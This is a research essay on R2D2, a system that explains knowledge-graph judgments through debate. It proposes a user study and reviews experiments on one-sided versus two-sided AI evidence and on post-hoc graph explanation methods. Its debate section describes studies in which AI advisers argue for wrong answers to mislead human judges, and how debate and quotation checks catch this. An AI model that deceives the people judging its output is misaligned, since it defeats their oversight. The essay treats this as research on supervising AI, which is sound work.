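Groups B to E all see six paths, so none of them gets more information than the others. Comparing A with B would show whether any facts about the person help, and comparing B with D would show whether trained agents choose better than chance. Comparing C with D isolates the opposing agent's contribution, and comparing D with E isolates the effect of the labels.

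Group C would get the supporting agent's paths for every statement, whatever the judge decided. Showing the arguments for the judge's answer would be more natural, but participants could then infer the answer from which side the arguments supported.

All groups would predict the judge's answer in the debate that supplied the paths for D and E. This would avoid the mismatch described earlier between an answer averaged over 50 debates and a display that shows only one.

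Each participant would first study 16 statements with the judge's answers, in their own group's format, and then predict its answers to 32 new ones. The judge should be wrong on half of the 32, wrongly accepting as many statements as it wrongly rejects. Group A matters here as well, because if the judge tends to accept common answers such as American nationality, people could learn this from the practice statements without ever seeing a path.

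The statements should be about people few participants would recognise, and participants should say when they do recognise someone. Each participant's 32 statements should come from a pool of several hundred, because otherwise the results would depend on a few unusual cases, as they did with Thatcher. A pilot would show whether the task is too easy or too hard. At the pace of the original quiz, which took at most ten minutes for ten statements, a session would last up to about 50 minutes.

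The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A standard formula for comparing two groups is:

n = 2 · (z₁ + z₂)² · s² / d²

Here n is the number of people per group, s is the standard deviation of their scores and d is the difference to be detected. If people predict about 60% of the answers correctly, chance alone makes scores on 32 statements vary with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Assuming that people also differ in ability by about 8 points, s is about 12. Suppose that d is 5 points, which is between one and two more correct predictions per person. For an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, z₂ is 0.84. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm divided among the four comparisons, z₁ is 2.50. This gives:

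n = 2 · (2.50 + 0.84)² · 12² / 5² ≈ 130

The full study would therefore need about 650 people. A smaller study could compare only B with D. With a single comparison, z₁ falls to 1.96 and the study needs about 90 people per group, or 180 in total. These figures are rough, and a pilot would give a better value for s.

The same participants could also take a short test of whether they know which arguments the judge relies on. They would see a debate and the judge's answer, then predict whether removing a specific path would change that answer. Researchers could find the correct responses by running the judge again on the remaining five paths. The judge's answer should change in half of the cases, so that always giving the same response would score 50%.

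Neither part would show whether R2D2 helps people at work, given what Buçinca and colleagues found about predictions and decisions. To test that, people who maintain knowledge graphs would have to check real triples, some with only the judge's answer and others with the arguments as well. The main result would be how often they overrule the judge when it is wrong and when it is right.

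## Do people judge better when they are shown evidence for both sides?

The R2D2 survey did not settle whether the opposing agent helps users. Other researchers have compared one-sided with two-sided evidence, mostly using systems that generate arguments about a text. In their studies, adding a second side usually helped people when the first side was wrong and made them somewhat less accurate when it was right.

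### Competing agents that can only quote

*Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) describes the system closest to R2D2. It assigns one agent to each answer of a multiple-choice question about a short text, and each agent picks sentences from the text that raise a trained model's probability for its answer. Like R2D2's agents, these agents can select evidence but can't comment on it.

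The researchers tested the agents on online workers, with 100 questions from each of two sets of English exams for Chinese students. RACE has four options per question, and DREAM has three. In the first experiment, the workers saw one sentence from one agent instead of the text. On RACE, the most convincing agent had this effect:

| | No sentence | One sentence from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the agent supported it | 52.5% | 74.6% |
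| Chose a particular wrong answer when the agent supported it | 15.8% | 31.1% |

One-sided evidence therefore almost doubled the appeal of a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, the agents for all the answers competed, and the workers read every agent's sentence. This came to about three sentences on RACE, compared with 18 in the full text. Perez and colleagues tried eight versions of the agents:

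| What people read | Correct, RACE | Correct, DREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 52.5% | 43.3% |
| Sentences most similar to the question | 69.7% | 79.1% |
| Competing agents, average of eight versions | 69.8% | 77.8% |
| Competing agents, best version | 73.2% | 83.8% |
| Sentences chosen by people | 73.5% | 82.3% |
| Full text | 82.3% | 93.0% |

Perez and colleagues report that people kept about 90% of their full-text accuracy while reading a fifth of the sentences, but this holds only for the best version on each set of questions. The version that did best on DREAM scored just 69.9% on RACE. The average version did no better than a simple search for sentences that resemble the question, which needs no opposing agents. The competition may therefore have helped mainly by finding relevant sentences.

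Readers can also judge less accurately when the agents choosing the evidence are more capable. On DREAM, readers' accuracy was 83.8% when the agents searched for sentences that would convince a small language model, and 75.0% when they used a larger one. The researchers explain that the agents using the larger model were better at finding evidence for wrong answers and slightly worse at finding it for right ones.

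### A chatbot that argues both ways

A language model can make things up when it writes its own arguments instead of quoting sentences from a text. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested such arguments on 80 online workers, who each judged 20 claims. Other people had written the claims to be hard to check, and half of them were true.

The researchers gave ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, ten passages from Wikipedia about each claim. For one group of workers, it wrote a verdict with an explanation. For another, it argued both that the claim was true and that it was false, and the workers saw the two arguments side by side. The table shows how often each group was right, depending on whether the one-sided explanation had the correct verdict:

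| What people saw | Explanation correct | Explanation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| One-sided explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong one-sided explanation did worse than people who had no help. Arguments for both sides removed this harm, but also much of the benefit of a correct explanation. ChatGPT's verdict was correct for 78% of the claims, so showing both sides lowered accuracy more often than it raised it. Weighting the two columns accordingly gives an overall accuracy of about 69% with both sides, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for one-sided explanations. People who read only the passages were 73% accurate, but they took two and a half minutes per claim, compared with one minute for a one-sided explanation.

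Some workers found the right answer because ChatGPT argued badly. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT's case against it included the objection that Neptune has 14 moons, which supports the claim. In 26.9% of the reasons they gave for their decisions, workers said that both arguments had reached the same answer, although ChatGPT was supposed to argue for opposite answers. A better model would make fewer of these mistakes, so people would lose a useful clue, but it might also argue better for the truth. It's therefore unclear whether people would do better or worse with it.

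Errors in other arguments were harder to spot. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers by number of wins. The supporting argument repeated this, and the opposing argument correctly placed him fifth. Without the passages, readers who didn't know baseball could only guess which argument was right.

In the experiment, people who read a one-sided explanation also saw ChatGPT's verdict, while people who read both sides didn't. Any difference between the two groups may therefore be due more to the missing verdict than to the second side.

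### Hiding the verdict or adding a side?

The experiment by Le and colleagues helps to separate these two effects. They asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. A simple classifier supplied the evidence, in the form of a weight for each feature of the house:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature | price) / P(feature | any other price)]

If a good location is three times as common among high-priced houses as among other houses, it gets a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of "high". A feature that is less common among high-priced houses gets a negative weight and counts against "high".

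Each person judged 12 houses, and the researchers chose houses so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. There were three groups:

| | Recommended price and its evidence | The same evidence, without naming the price | Evidence for all three prices, no recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
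| Average time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Over-reliance usually means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines it this way. Two of these groups never saw the classifier's answer, so their over-reliance figure only measures how often they made the same mistake as the classifier. The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's confidence in their answer (from 0 to 1) and the result (1 if they were right, 0 if they were wrong).

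Hiding the recommendation lowered over-reliance by about 20 percentage points. Adding the evidence for the other two prices lowered it by less than one more percentage point, but reduced under-reliance by 17 points, so people who could compare all the options agreed with the classifier more often when it was right. We would expect the opposite if evidence for the wrong options had confused them.

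However, the middle group had an unusually hard task because its members had to guess which price the evidence was about. Some of the drop in under-reliance may come from labelling the evidence. The first group also saw some evidence against the recommendation, because the weights for the recommended price could be negative. The experiment therefore tests the value of seeing the alternatives more than the value of seeing counter-evidence.

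Le and colleagues also asked 95 other people to explain their choices, and found two typical difficulties. For one house, the evidence for "low" and "medium" was about equally strong. People noticed this and relied on what they knew about houses. For another house, all the evidence favoured "medium" and much of it counted strongly against "high". The correct answer was "high", but everyone in the group that saw all three options chose "medium", so showing every side doesn't help when the evidence as a whole favours the wrong answer.

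### Why studies of written debates disagree

Researchers have also tested debates written in ordinary prose, with people as judges. Early results were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions with one right and one wrong answer about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Professional writers wrote an argument for each answer, supported by up to three quotations. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any help they were given.

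The workers did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations for both answers. Adding the arguments to the quotations did not help. Parrish and colleagues suggested that the arguments might have failed because neither writer responded to the other.

A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested this idea. Writers now added a reply to each argument, and 16 selected judges had up to five minutes for each decision. After reading all the arguments and replies, judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. Judges who saw only the quotations were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. In the remaining cases, judges abstained. The differences were not statistically significant, and the increase in wrong answers disappeared when the researchers gave judges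 a stronger incentive to abstain.

Two later studies used the same collection of stories and found clear gains, but they compared debate with talking to a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. In both studies, the judges couldn't read the story. Software marked which quotations matched the story word for word.

| | Who argued | Correct after a debate | Correct after one adviser |
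|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | 84% | 74% |
| Same study | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* | GPT-4 Turbo | 88% | 78% |

Michael and colleagues had 19 participants, mostly from a university debate team, take turns arguing and judging. The judge decided when to stop, on average after 2.7 rounds of debate or 4.0 with one adviser. The result is less certain than it looks, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added the single adviser only in June, when the participants had more practice and the group had changed. The difference between 84% and 74% was only just significant (p = 0.04).

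Khan and colleagues used 21 judges, who made 953 decisions. The debates always had three rounds, and the total length was limited to 900 words whether one or both sides spoke. Without help, people were right 60% of the time. Letting the judge ask questions during a debate made no difference to accuracy.

These results are compatible with those of Parrish and colleagues, whose comparison group already saw quotations for both answers. Their two studies tested whether arguments help people who have two-sided evidence, while the later studies tested whether two sides help more than one. All four are consistent with the idea that most of the benefit comes from the second side's evidence, not from the prose around it. The experiments with model judges described earlier also support this idea, since replies added little. In those experiments, Arnesen and colleagues also found that debate had the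 same 9-point advantage over a lone advocate on easy and hard questions. These findings are fairly encouraging for R2D2, which shows evidence from both sides and no prose.

The judges' access to the story matters too. Parrish and colleagues let their judges look up a disputed passage, at least briefly, so an opponent had less to reveal. Judges who can't see the story depend on somebody else to show them what an adviser has left out. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong decisions after talks with one human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An opponent can supply that evidence, but only if they find it. In 46% of the wrong decisions after human debates, the honest debater hadn't made good use of the evidence, and in 38% the judge had overlooked a clear argument.

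The debaters' skill probably explains why debate helped in the study with GPT-4 Turbo but not in the one with GPT-4. In the GPT-4 study, 35% of the text that the model quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people. GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges, who found the right answer 87% of the time when it was a dishonest adviser but only 60% of the time when a person was, so a second side had little deception to correct. In the other study, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one. In their tests with model judges, more persuasive arguments made the judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

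They also warn that their result depends on the quotation check. Without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell, much like the readers who had to guess about Joe Torre. R2D2 protects its users in a similar way by restricting its arguments to triples from the graph.

### People who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on claims about COVID-19, a subject they already had opinions about, whereas hardly anyone has an opinion about an obscure science fiction story before reading about it. Some judges held mainstream views and others were sceptical of the scientific consensus.

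| | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| AI debate, all judges | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser, all judges | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| AI debate, mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| One AI adviser, mainstream judges | 63.4% | 55.9% |

Debate helped people with mainstream views most. A single adviser talked some of them out of correct beliefs, and debate mostly prevented this. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points in this group and about 10 points overall, so it must have been smaller among the sceptics. This weakens the hope that two-sided evidence will correct false beliefs, because the people who gained most already agreed with the science.

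### How often must the system be wrong?

A second side is worth having if it prevents more mistakes than it causes. If it raises accuracy by g points when the system is wrong and lowers it by l points when the system is right, it pays off when the system's error rate is above:

l / (g + l)

Three of the studies report enough to estimate this:

| | System right: one side | System right: both sides | System wrong: one side | System wrong: both sides | Error rate above which both sides are better |
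|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 87% | 73% | 35% | 56% | 40% |
| Le and colleagues | 82% | 76% | 26% | 47% | 24% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 88% | 84% | 60% | 84% | 14% |

Some of these figures depend on assumptions. For Le and colleagues, I subtracted over-reliance and under-reliance from 100%, following the paper's formulas. But under the paper's verbal definition of over-reliance, some of the people who avoided the classifier's mistake may have chosen another wrong price. For Michael and colleagues, the 88% depends on the assumption that exactly half of the human advisers were honest.

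The estimates also assume that people behave the same way whatever the error rate, but people would probably trust an adviser more if it rarely misled them.

The thresholds differ widely, so the value of showing a second side depends heavily on the set-up. R2D2's judge was wrong about roughly 25% of the test triples from FB15k-237. At that rate, showing both sides would lower users' accuracy by about 5 points based on the figures from Si and colleagues, barely change it based on those from Le and colleagues, and raise it by about 3 points based on those from Michael and colleagues. The quality of the false side probably explains part of this spread, since ChatGPT could invent facts, while the human debaters had an opponent who could expose any they invented.

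Many systems in use are wrong far less often than the single advisers in the debate studies. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies a more realistic setup, open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it has chosen, with or without an additional safeguard. Miller, who proposed showing evidence without a recommendation, accepts that recommendations may still be best when there are many decisions to make. Cleaning up a graph with billions of facts would be such a case, and a curator might want to see both sides only for triples the classifier is unsure about.

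Another difference is that R2D2 shows its verdict along with the arguments, while all these two-sided displays left the verdict out. If hiding the verdict is what reduces over-reliance, as the house-price experiment suggests, R2D2's users may accept its mistakes as readily as if they had seen only one side.

### Is false balance a measurable problem?

The drop from 87% to 73% in the ChatGPT experiment could be due to false balance or to the missing verdict. The people who read the Wikipedia passages are a fairer comparison, since they had no verdict either. In cases where ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was correct, the Wikipedia readers were right 79% of the time, 6 points more often than the people who read both arguments. With only 16 people in each group, this difference could easily be due to chance.

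The second study by Parrish and colleagues found a small increase in wrong answers, which points in the same direction and is equally uncertain. The house-price experiment points the other way, because evidence for the alternatives made people more likely to agree with a correct classifier. If false balance had a large effect on questions like these, it should have been easier to find.

But most of these researchers deliberately chose hard questions, for which some doubt is reasonable. False balance is more worrying for obvious facts, such as Feynman's nationality. To measure it, researchers could show two groups the same correct verdicts on easy questions, give one group only supporting evidence and the other evidence for both sides, and count how often each group rejects the verdicts.

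The amount of reading is a less likely explanation. People who saw the evidence for all three house prices took no longer than those who saw it for one. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, workers typically spent 54 seconds on a question with quotations and 57 seconds when they also had the arguments, so many probably skimmed. But the judges in the second study had plenty of time, and the arguments still didn't help them.

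### Right answers without understanding the system

The accuracy figures in these studies all measure whether people answered the question correctly, not whether they could predict the system's answer. Measures of reliance don't show whether people could predict it either. *Show me the evidence* measures how often participants use an AI system's predictions, but someone who accepts every prediction from a system that is nearly always right will rely on it successfully without understanding it.

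Perez and colleagues could have tested readers' understanding of the model with the materials they already had. Their agents chose sentences for their effect on a particular language model, so they could have asked readers which answer that model would give. Le and colleagues came a little closer to testing understanding, because some of their participants noticed when the evidence was evenly split and concluded that the classifier was unsure. Le and colleagues had calculated the classifier's uncertainty for every house, so they could have checked these impressions by asking participants to estimate it.

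## How do extracted arguments compare with post-hoc explanations of knowledge-graph models?

R2D2's arguments explain only its own judge's decisions, so a curator who already uses another model needs a post-hoc method. Most post-hoc methods for knowledge graphs explain how a model fills in a missing object. For (Richard Feynman, nationality, ?), the model ranks all possible objects, and the method explains why it ranked the USA first. R2D2 instead explains why its judge classifies a complete triple as true or false.

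### Keeping only the links a network needs

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the node's current vector with messages from its neighbours. With two rounds of messages, only links within about two steps of Feynman or the USA can affect the prediction of a link between them. That can still be thousands of links, because the USA has so many neighbours.

GNNExplainer, which Ying and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks for a small part of this graph that is enough for the network to make the same prediction. It keeps the trained network fixed and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1, which scales the messages sent along that link. The set of weights is called a mask. The method then adjusts the mask to minimise:

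loss = −log P(same prediction | weighted graph) + penalties

The penalties are lower for masks with few links and with weights close to 0 or 1. Suppose the network gives the USA a probability of 0.90 with the full graph. If three links alone give 0.85, the first term of the loss is 0.16. Three links that give 0.20 would raise that term to 1.61, so GNNExplainer selects the first three.

This loss measures whether the remaining links are enough for the prediction, not whether they are necessary. If Feynman's home in Queens and his degree from MIT are each enough on their own, GNNExplainer can keep one and drop the other. A user might then wrongly conclude that the dropped fact did not contribute to the prediction.

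Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) also point out in *PaGE-Link* that GNNExplainer was originally applied to classifying single nodes or whole graphs. But a predicted link has two ends, and the links GNNExplainer selects may be connected to neither. For example, the mask might keep "MIT is located in the USA" but not the link from Feynman to MIT.

### Changing the facts a model learned from

Embedding models such as TransE and ComplEx need a different approach, because they don't use the graph when they make a prediction. They use only the vectors they learned in training, so deleting a link afterwards changes nothing. Kelpie, a method that Rossi and colleagues published in 2022, therefore asks what the model would have predicted if it had learned from different facts. Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *GRainsaCK*, describe how it searches:

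1. Kelpie collects all the training facts that mention the subject, here Feynman.
2. It keeps the most promising ones, based on paths in the graph.
3. It combines these into small sets, which are the candidate explanations.
4. It estimates the effect of each set by retraining part of the model.

If Kelpie keeps 20 facts and allows up to four per set, there are 6,195 candidate sets. Retraining the whole model for each would take far too long, so Kelpie uses shortcuts.

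It produces two kinds of explanation. A necessary explanation is a set of facts that the prediction depended on. *From Latent to Lucid* (2024) defines it as the smallest set whose removal, followed by retraining, makes the prediction false. Lonardi, Badreddine and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Post-hoc Explanations of Knowledge Graph Completions*, measure its effect by how far the predicted object falls in the ranking:

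effect = rank after removal − rank before removal

If the USA falls from first place to fourth, the effect is 3.

The facts in a sufficient explanation should be enough on their own to produce the prediction. Kelpie tests this by adding the facts to other entities, because an embedding model trained on only three or four triples can't learn useful vectors. For example, it might add "studied at MIT" to the German physicist Werner Heisenberg and check whether the USA rises in the ranking of his possible nationalities. Rossi and colleagues averaged this rise over ten entities, which is less than 0.1% of the entities in FB15k-237.

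This substitute for sufficiency can leave out part of the reason. In an example from Lonardi and colleagues, a graph links Paris to Europe through Île-de-France and France. All three links together are enough to conclude that Paris is in Europe, but Kelpie can return only the first, because the facts it transfers must mention Paris.

Lonardi and colleagues also tested how well necessary explanations work. They trained ComplEx on FB15k-237 and picked 50 test triples for which it ranked the correct object first. They then removed the facts each method selected, retrained the model and checked the new ranking. Two of the other methods, Data Poisoning and CRIAGE, estimate a fact's influence without retraining, and the AnyBURL Explainer uses logical rules found in the graph.

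| | Facts removed, on average | Object still in first place | Average fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelpie | 3.92 | 72% | 0.58 |
| Data Poisoning | 1 | 80% | 0.30 |
| Kelpie, limited to one fact | 1 | 78% | 0.28 |
| AnyBURL Explainer | 1 | 86% | 0.16 |
| CRIAGE | 1 | 96% | 0.14 |

After the researchers removed the facts Kelpie had selected, 36 of the 50 predictions still ranked first. By the definition in *From Latent to Lucid*, these 36 explanations weren't necessary. In the other 14, the predicted object fell by only about two places on average. One likely reason is that the graph usually contains other facts that support the same answer, but Kelpie's shortcuts may also have missed better sets of facts.

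The differences between methods are hard to interpret. Kelpie had the largest effect, but it also removed almost four times as many facts. With 50 predictions, the gap between 72% and 80% is only four cases. The table has no row for removing random facts, so it doesn't show how much of the change comes from retraining or from losing facts, regardless of which ones.

### Showing only paths from subject to object

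PaGE-Link, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also learns a mask for a graph neural network, but it returns only paths that connect the subject to the object. It first removes nodes with very few links, which are unlikely to lie on a useful path. It then adjusts the mask so that the network still makes the prediction and the links with high weights form good paths. Each path gets a score:

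score = sum over its links of [log(weight of the link) − log(number of links at the next node)]

The second term penalises paths through generic nodes. If a shop recommends vanilla ice cream to someone who bought vanilla cookies, "both are vanilla" is a better explanation than "both are groceries".

This preference makes the paths easier to read, but it can also make them less faithful. Suppose a network predicts Feynman's nationality mainly from the fact that he spoke English, so the mask gives that link a weight of 0.9 and gives "lived in Queens" only 0.1. English has 1,000 links in the graph and Queens has 50. Each path has a second link, to the USA, and if these second links have equal weights, only the first links affect the comparison. The English link contributes log 0.9 − log 1,000, or about −7.0, and the Queens link contributes log 0.1 − log 50, or about −6.2. PaGE-Link would rank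 the path through Queens higher, although its first link has a ninth of the weight of the English link. In the next round of training, it would also raise the weights of links on the highest-ranked paths, though the need to preserve the prediction would limit this.

Zhang and colleagues' main experiment can't show whether PaGE-Link's explanations reflect what the network learned. They added an artificial link wherever an author and a paper were already connected by a short path through nodes with few links. They then trained a network to predict the new links and treated the short paths as the correct explanations. PaGE-Link's mask separated the links on these paths from other links with a ROC AUC of 0.928, compared with 0.829 for GNNExplainer. On a second, fully artificial graph, the figures were 0.954 and 0.608. But PaGE-Link looks for the same kind of path that the researchers defined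 as correct, so it could score well even if the network had learned something else.

RAW-Explainer, the method by Kubo and colleagues mentioned earlier with deletion tests, is more recent. It trains one small network to assign the weights for all predictions, whereas GNNExplainer and PaGE-Link learn a new mask for each one. It also uses random walks to favour connected links. On the graph of English word meanings, its 1,000-link explanations had an average of 1.39 separate pieces, compared with 8.66 for PG-Explainer, an older method that also trains a single network.

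When NBFNet received only the links each explainer selected, RAW-Explainer scored highest at most explanation sizes on all four of Kubo and colleagues' graphs. On FB15k-237, however, PG-Explainer did better with 25 or 50 links. RAW-Explainer did better there only with 75 or more, and few users would read that many links to understand one prediction.

In these experiments, the researchers trained RAW-Explainer to select links that help NBFNet find the true answer, even when NBFNet gave a different one. If NBFNet wrongly ranked Austria first for Feynman, the training would reward links that point to the USA, but a curator investigating the mistake would want to know why NBFNet ranked Austria first.

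### What each method might return for Feynman

The outputs in this table are invented examples, except R2D2's, which comes from the published debate. The methods explain different models, so their outputs could differ even if every explanation were faithful.

| | Possible output | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Feynman studied at MIT; MIT is located in the USA; Feynman worked at Caltech | Which few links are enough for this network to predict the USA? |
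| Kelpie, necessary | Feynman lived in Queens; Feynman studied at MIT | Without which training facts would the model have ranked the USA lower? |
| Kelpie, sufficient | Feynman studied at MIT | Which of Feynman's facts would make the model predict the USA for other people? |
| PaGE-Link | Feynman lived in Queens, which is located in the USA | Which short, specific path connects Feynman to the USA and supports the prediction? |
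| R2D2 | For: he lived in Queens, which is located in the USA. Against: he has Russian ethnicity, and Russian people live in Tajikistan | Which paths did the two agents give the judge? |

Either fact alone can support the prediction here, so both must be removed to change it. Kelpie's necessary explanation therefore has two facts, and its sufficient explanation has only one. The two explanations are consistent, but a user who saw only the sufficient one might think that Queens didn't matter.

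None of these outputs explains why Feynman was American. If he had never lived in Queens, the model might have ranked the USA lower, but his nationality would have been the same. Lonardi and colleagues give the same warning about drug research, where a model may use one drug's interaction with another to predict that the first treats a disease. The explanation describes what influenced the model, but only laboratory experiments can show whether the interaction affects the treatment.

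### Five differences from R2D2

| | R2D2 | GNNExplainer | Kelpie | PaGE-Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model does it explain? | Its own judge | A trained graph neural network | A trained embedding model | A trained graph neural network |
| What ties the explanation to the output? | The judge receives the paths | The same network makes the prediction from the weighted links | The prediction should get worse after removal and retraining | As for GNNExplainer, with an added preference for short, specific paths |
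| Does it show evidence against the decision? | Yes, always | No | No | No |
| What does it cost on FB15k-237? | Up to 4 hours of training, then 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per triple | About 2.4 seconds per question | Partial retraining for many sets of facts | About 1.4 seconds per question |
| Must the user replace the classifier? | Yes | No | No | No |

R2D2's judge bases its decision on the extracted paths, although the user sees only six of the 300. Explanations from GNNExplainer and PaGE-Link are less closely tied to the model's output, because they are reconstructed for a prediction the network made from the full graph. Kelpie links its explanations to the output through a second, retrained model.

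The post-hoc methods don't search for evidence against a prediction, but some of them could. Kelpie, for example, could look for facts whose removal raises the predicted object's score. It would have to use the score rather than the rank, because an object already ranked first can't rise any further. Zhang and colleagues explain only the links that the network predicts, because they consider it less useful to explain why it doesn't predict others. That makes sense for a shop, where customers rarely ask why an arbitrary product wasn't recommended. But a curator who removes false facts from a graph needs to know why the model rejects a fact, and R2D2 provides reasons for this.

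The costs are rough estimates. Hildebrandt and colleagues report one to two hours for testing. FB15k-237 has 20,466 true test triples, and the researchers added a false one for each, so this comes to between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds per triple for all 50 debates. Kubo and colleagues measured how long each post-hoc method took to explain NBFNet's answers on the same graph:

| | Total time | Time per question |
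|---|---|---|
| PG-Explainer | 48 minutes | 0.07 seconds |
| RAW-Explainer | 128 minutes | 0.19 seconds |
| PaGE-Link | 940 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| GNNExplainer | 1,663 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Power-Link, a later path-based method | 9,577 minutes | 14 seconds |

The last column assumes two questions per test triple, one with a missing subject and one with a missing object. The two research groups used different machines and tasks, so small differences in time aren't meaningful. But R2D2's explanations don't seem to take unusually long to produce, even though its time includes making the decision. Any of these methods except perhaps Power-Link would be fast enough for a curator who checks one triple at a time.

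Having to replace the classifier is probably the largest practical drawback of R2D2. A company that switched to get explanations might lose accuracy on a sparse graph, and it would have to check every process that depends on the old model's scores.

### What have user tests measured?

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people ranging from graduate students to professors, some of whom knew nothing about graph neural networks. Each question showed a paper that a network had recommended to an author, with explanations from PaGE-Link and from adapted versions of GNNExplainer and PG-Explainer. Respondents chose the best explanation of why the model had made the recommendation. The survey covered 100 recommendations and collected 340 answers, and PaGE-Link was the choice in 78.79% of them. (No whole number out of 340 gives exactly this percentage, though 260 out of 330 does.)

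The result shows, unsurprisingly, that people prefer connected paths to scattered links. In one example, the network recommended a paper to the computer scientist Vipin Kumar, and PaGE-Link's explanation was that one of his co-authors had written it. This is plausible, but respondents could not check whether the network had used that reason. The survey therefore measured whether respondents found the explanations plausible, not whether they understood the network.

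Barile and colleagues want to measure understanding without having to recruit people. Their software, GRainsaCK, compares post-hoc methods by forward simulation, with a language model in place of the user. The language model answers a question such as (Richard Feynman, nationality, ?) twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The explanation's score is:

score = match with explanation − match without explanation

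A match is 1 if the language model gives the same answer as the model under study, and 0 otherwise. An explanation scores 1 if it turns a mismatch into a match, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if it makes no difference. Any reasonable explanation for Feynman would probably score 0, because a language model would already answer that he was American without one.

A more basic problem with the test is that the prompt tells the language model to complete the triple to make a true statement, not to predict the answer of the model under study. GRainsaCK also selects triples from the graph whose correct object the model under study ranked near the top, so the true answer and that model's answer are nearly always the same. As in the simulation tests described earlier, a high score may only mean that the explanation helps the language model find the true answer.

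The explanation can also reveal the answer. If it includes "Queens is located in the USA", the language model can pick the only country mentioned. PaGE-Link's paths would always reveal the answer, because each ends at the predicted object. R2D2's paths reveal less of it, because the question already names the object and the user has to predict only whether the judge will accept it.

To check whether language models can stand in for people, GRainsaCK compares its scores with existing datasets of explanations. One dataset, about French royal families, includes users' ratings of how intuitive each explanation was. But an intuitive explanation doesn't necessarily help anyone predict a model's output, so agreement with these ratings wouldn't validate a test of forward simulation. The paper presents the software and leaves the comparison of methods for later.

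Neither these tests nor the R2D2 survey compared R2D2's arguments with a post-hoc explanation. A larger study with other baselines, like the one Hildebrandt and colleagues announced, could make that comparison. It would have to avoid the problem with OCEAN, where each explanation belonged to a different classifier. Researchers could do this by explaining R2D2's judge twice, once with the agents' arguments and once with a post-hoc method that estimates how much each path contributed.

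### Should explanations be part of the model?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues against explaining models after they are trained. Ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions, so the parts that researchers later inspect need not correspond to how the model works. For example, researchers may be able to read a person's profession from a model's internal vectors, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. The same objection applies to a mask, since the network never learned to make predictions from three weighted links.

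Defenders of post-hoc methods can answer that some of the explanations can be tested directly. If Kelpie identifies two facts as necessary, a researcher can remove them, retrain the model and check the ranking. Lonardi and colleagues note that this answers a question a chemist might ask, such as whether the model would rank a predicted reaction lower if it had not been trained on another one. For most of the explanations they checked, the object stayed in first place after the facts were removed. Post-hoc explanations are therefore not guaranteed to be correct, but researchers can check individual explanations and discard the bad ones.

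Building the explanation into the model can limit the information available to the model. R2D2's judge receives two-step paths, while the version of NBFNet that Kubo and colleagues explained has six layers and can combine facts from up to six steps away. They also say that NeuralLP and DRUM, which learn readable logical rules from a graph, generally perform worse than the best graph neural networks.

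Madsen and colleagues dispute that such a loss in performance is inevitable. They built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its internal state through a layer of concepts with names people can understand. The score of each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from this layer. They found that the concept layer made models slightly worse, but that the gap didn't grow across a thousandfold range of computing power. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The researchers work for Guide Labs, which developed the model. Their results are about text, so they don't show that a built-in explanation would reduce performance as little on a knowledge graph.

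Built-in explanations can also omit information that the model uses. No fixed list of concepts covers everything in a text, so the kind of model that Steerling-8B builds on has an "unknown" part that captures the rest. Users can see how much this part contributed to a prediction, but not what it means. Similarly, R2D2's judge can store facts about Leonardo DiCaprio in an embedding, and R2D2 doesn't show what those facts are or how much they contributed.

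A model already in use needs a post-hoc explanation, checked with a deletion test. Someone free to choose a new classifier can use R2D2 to get evidence for and against a decision, though its arguments also need deletion tests.
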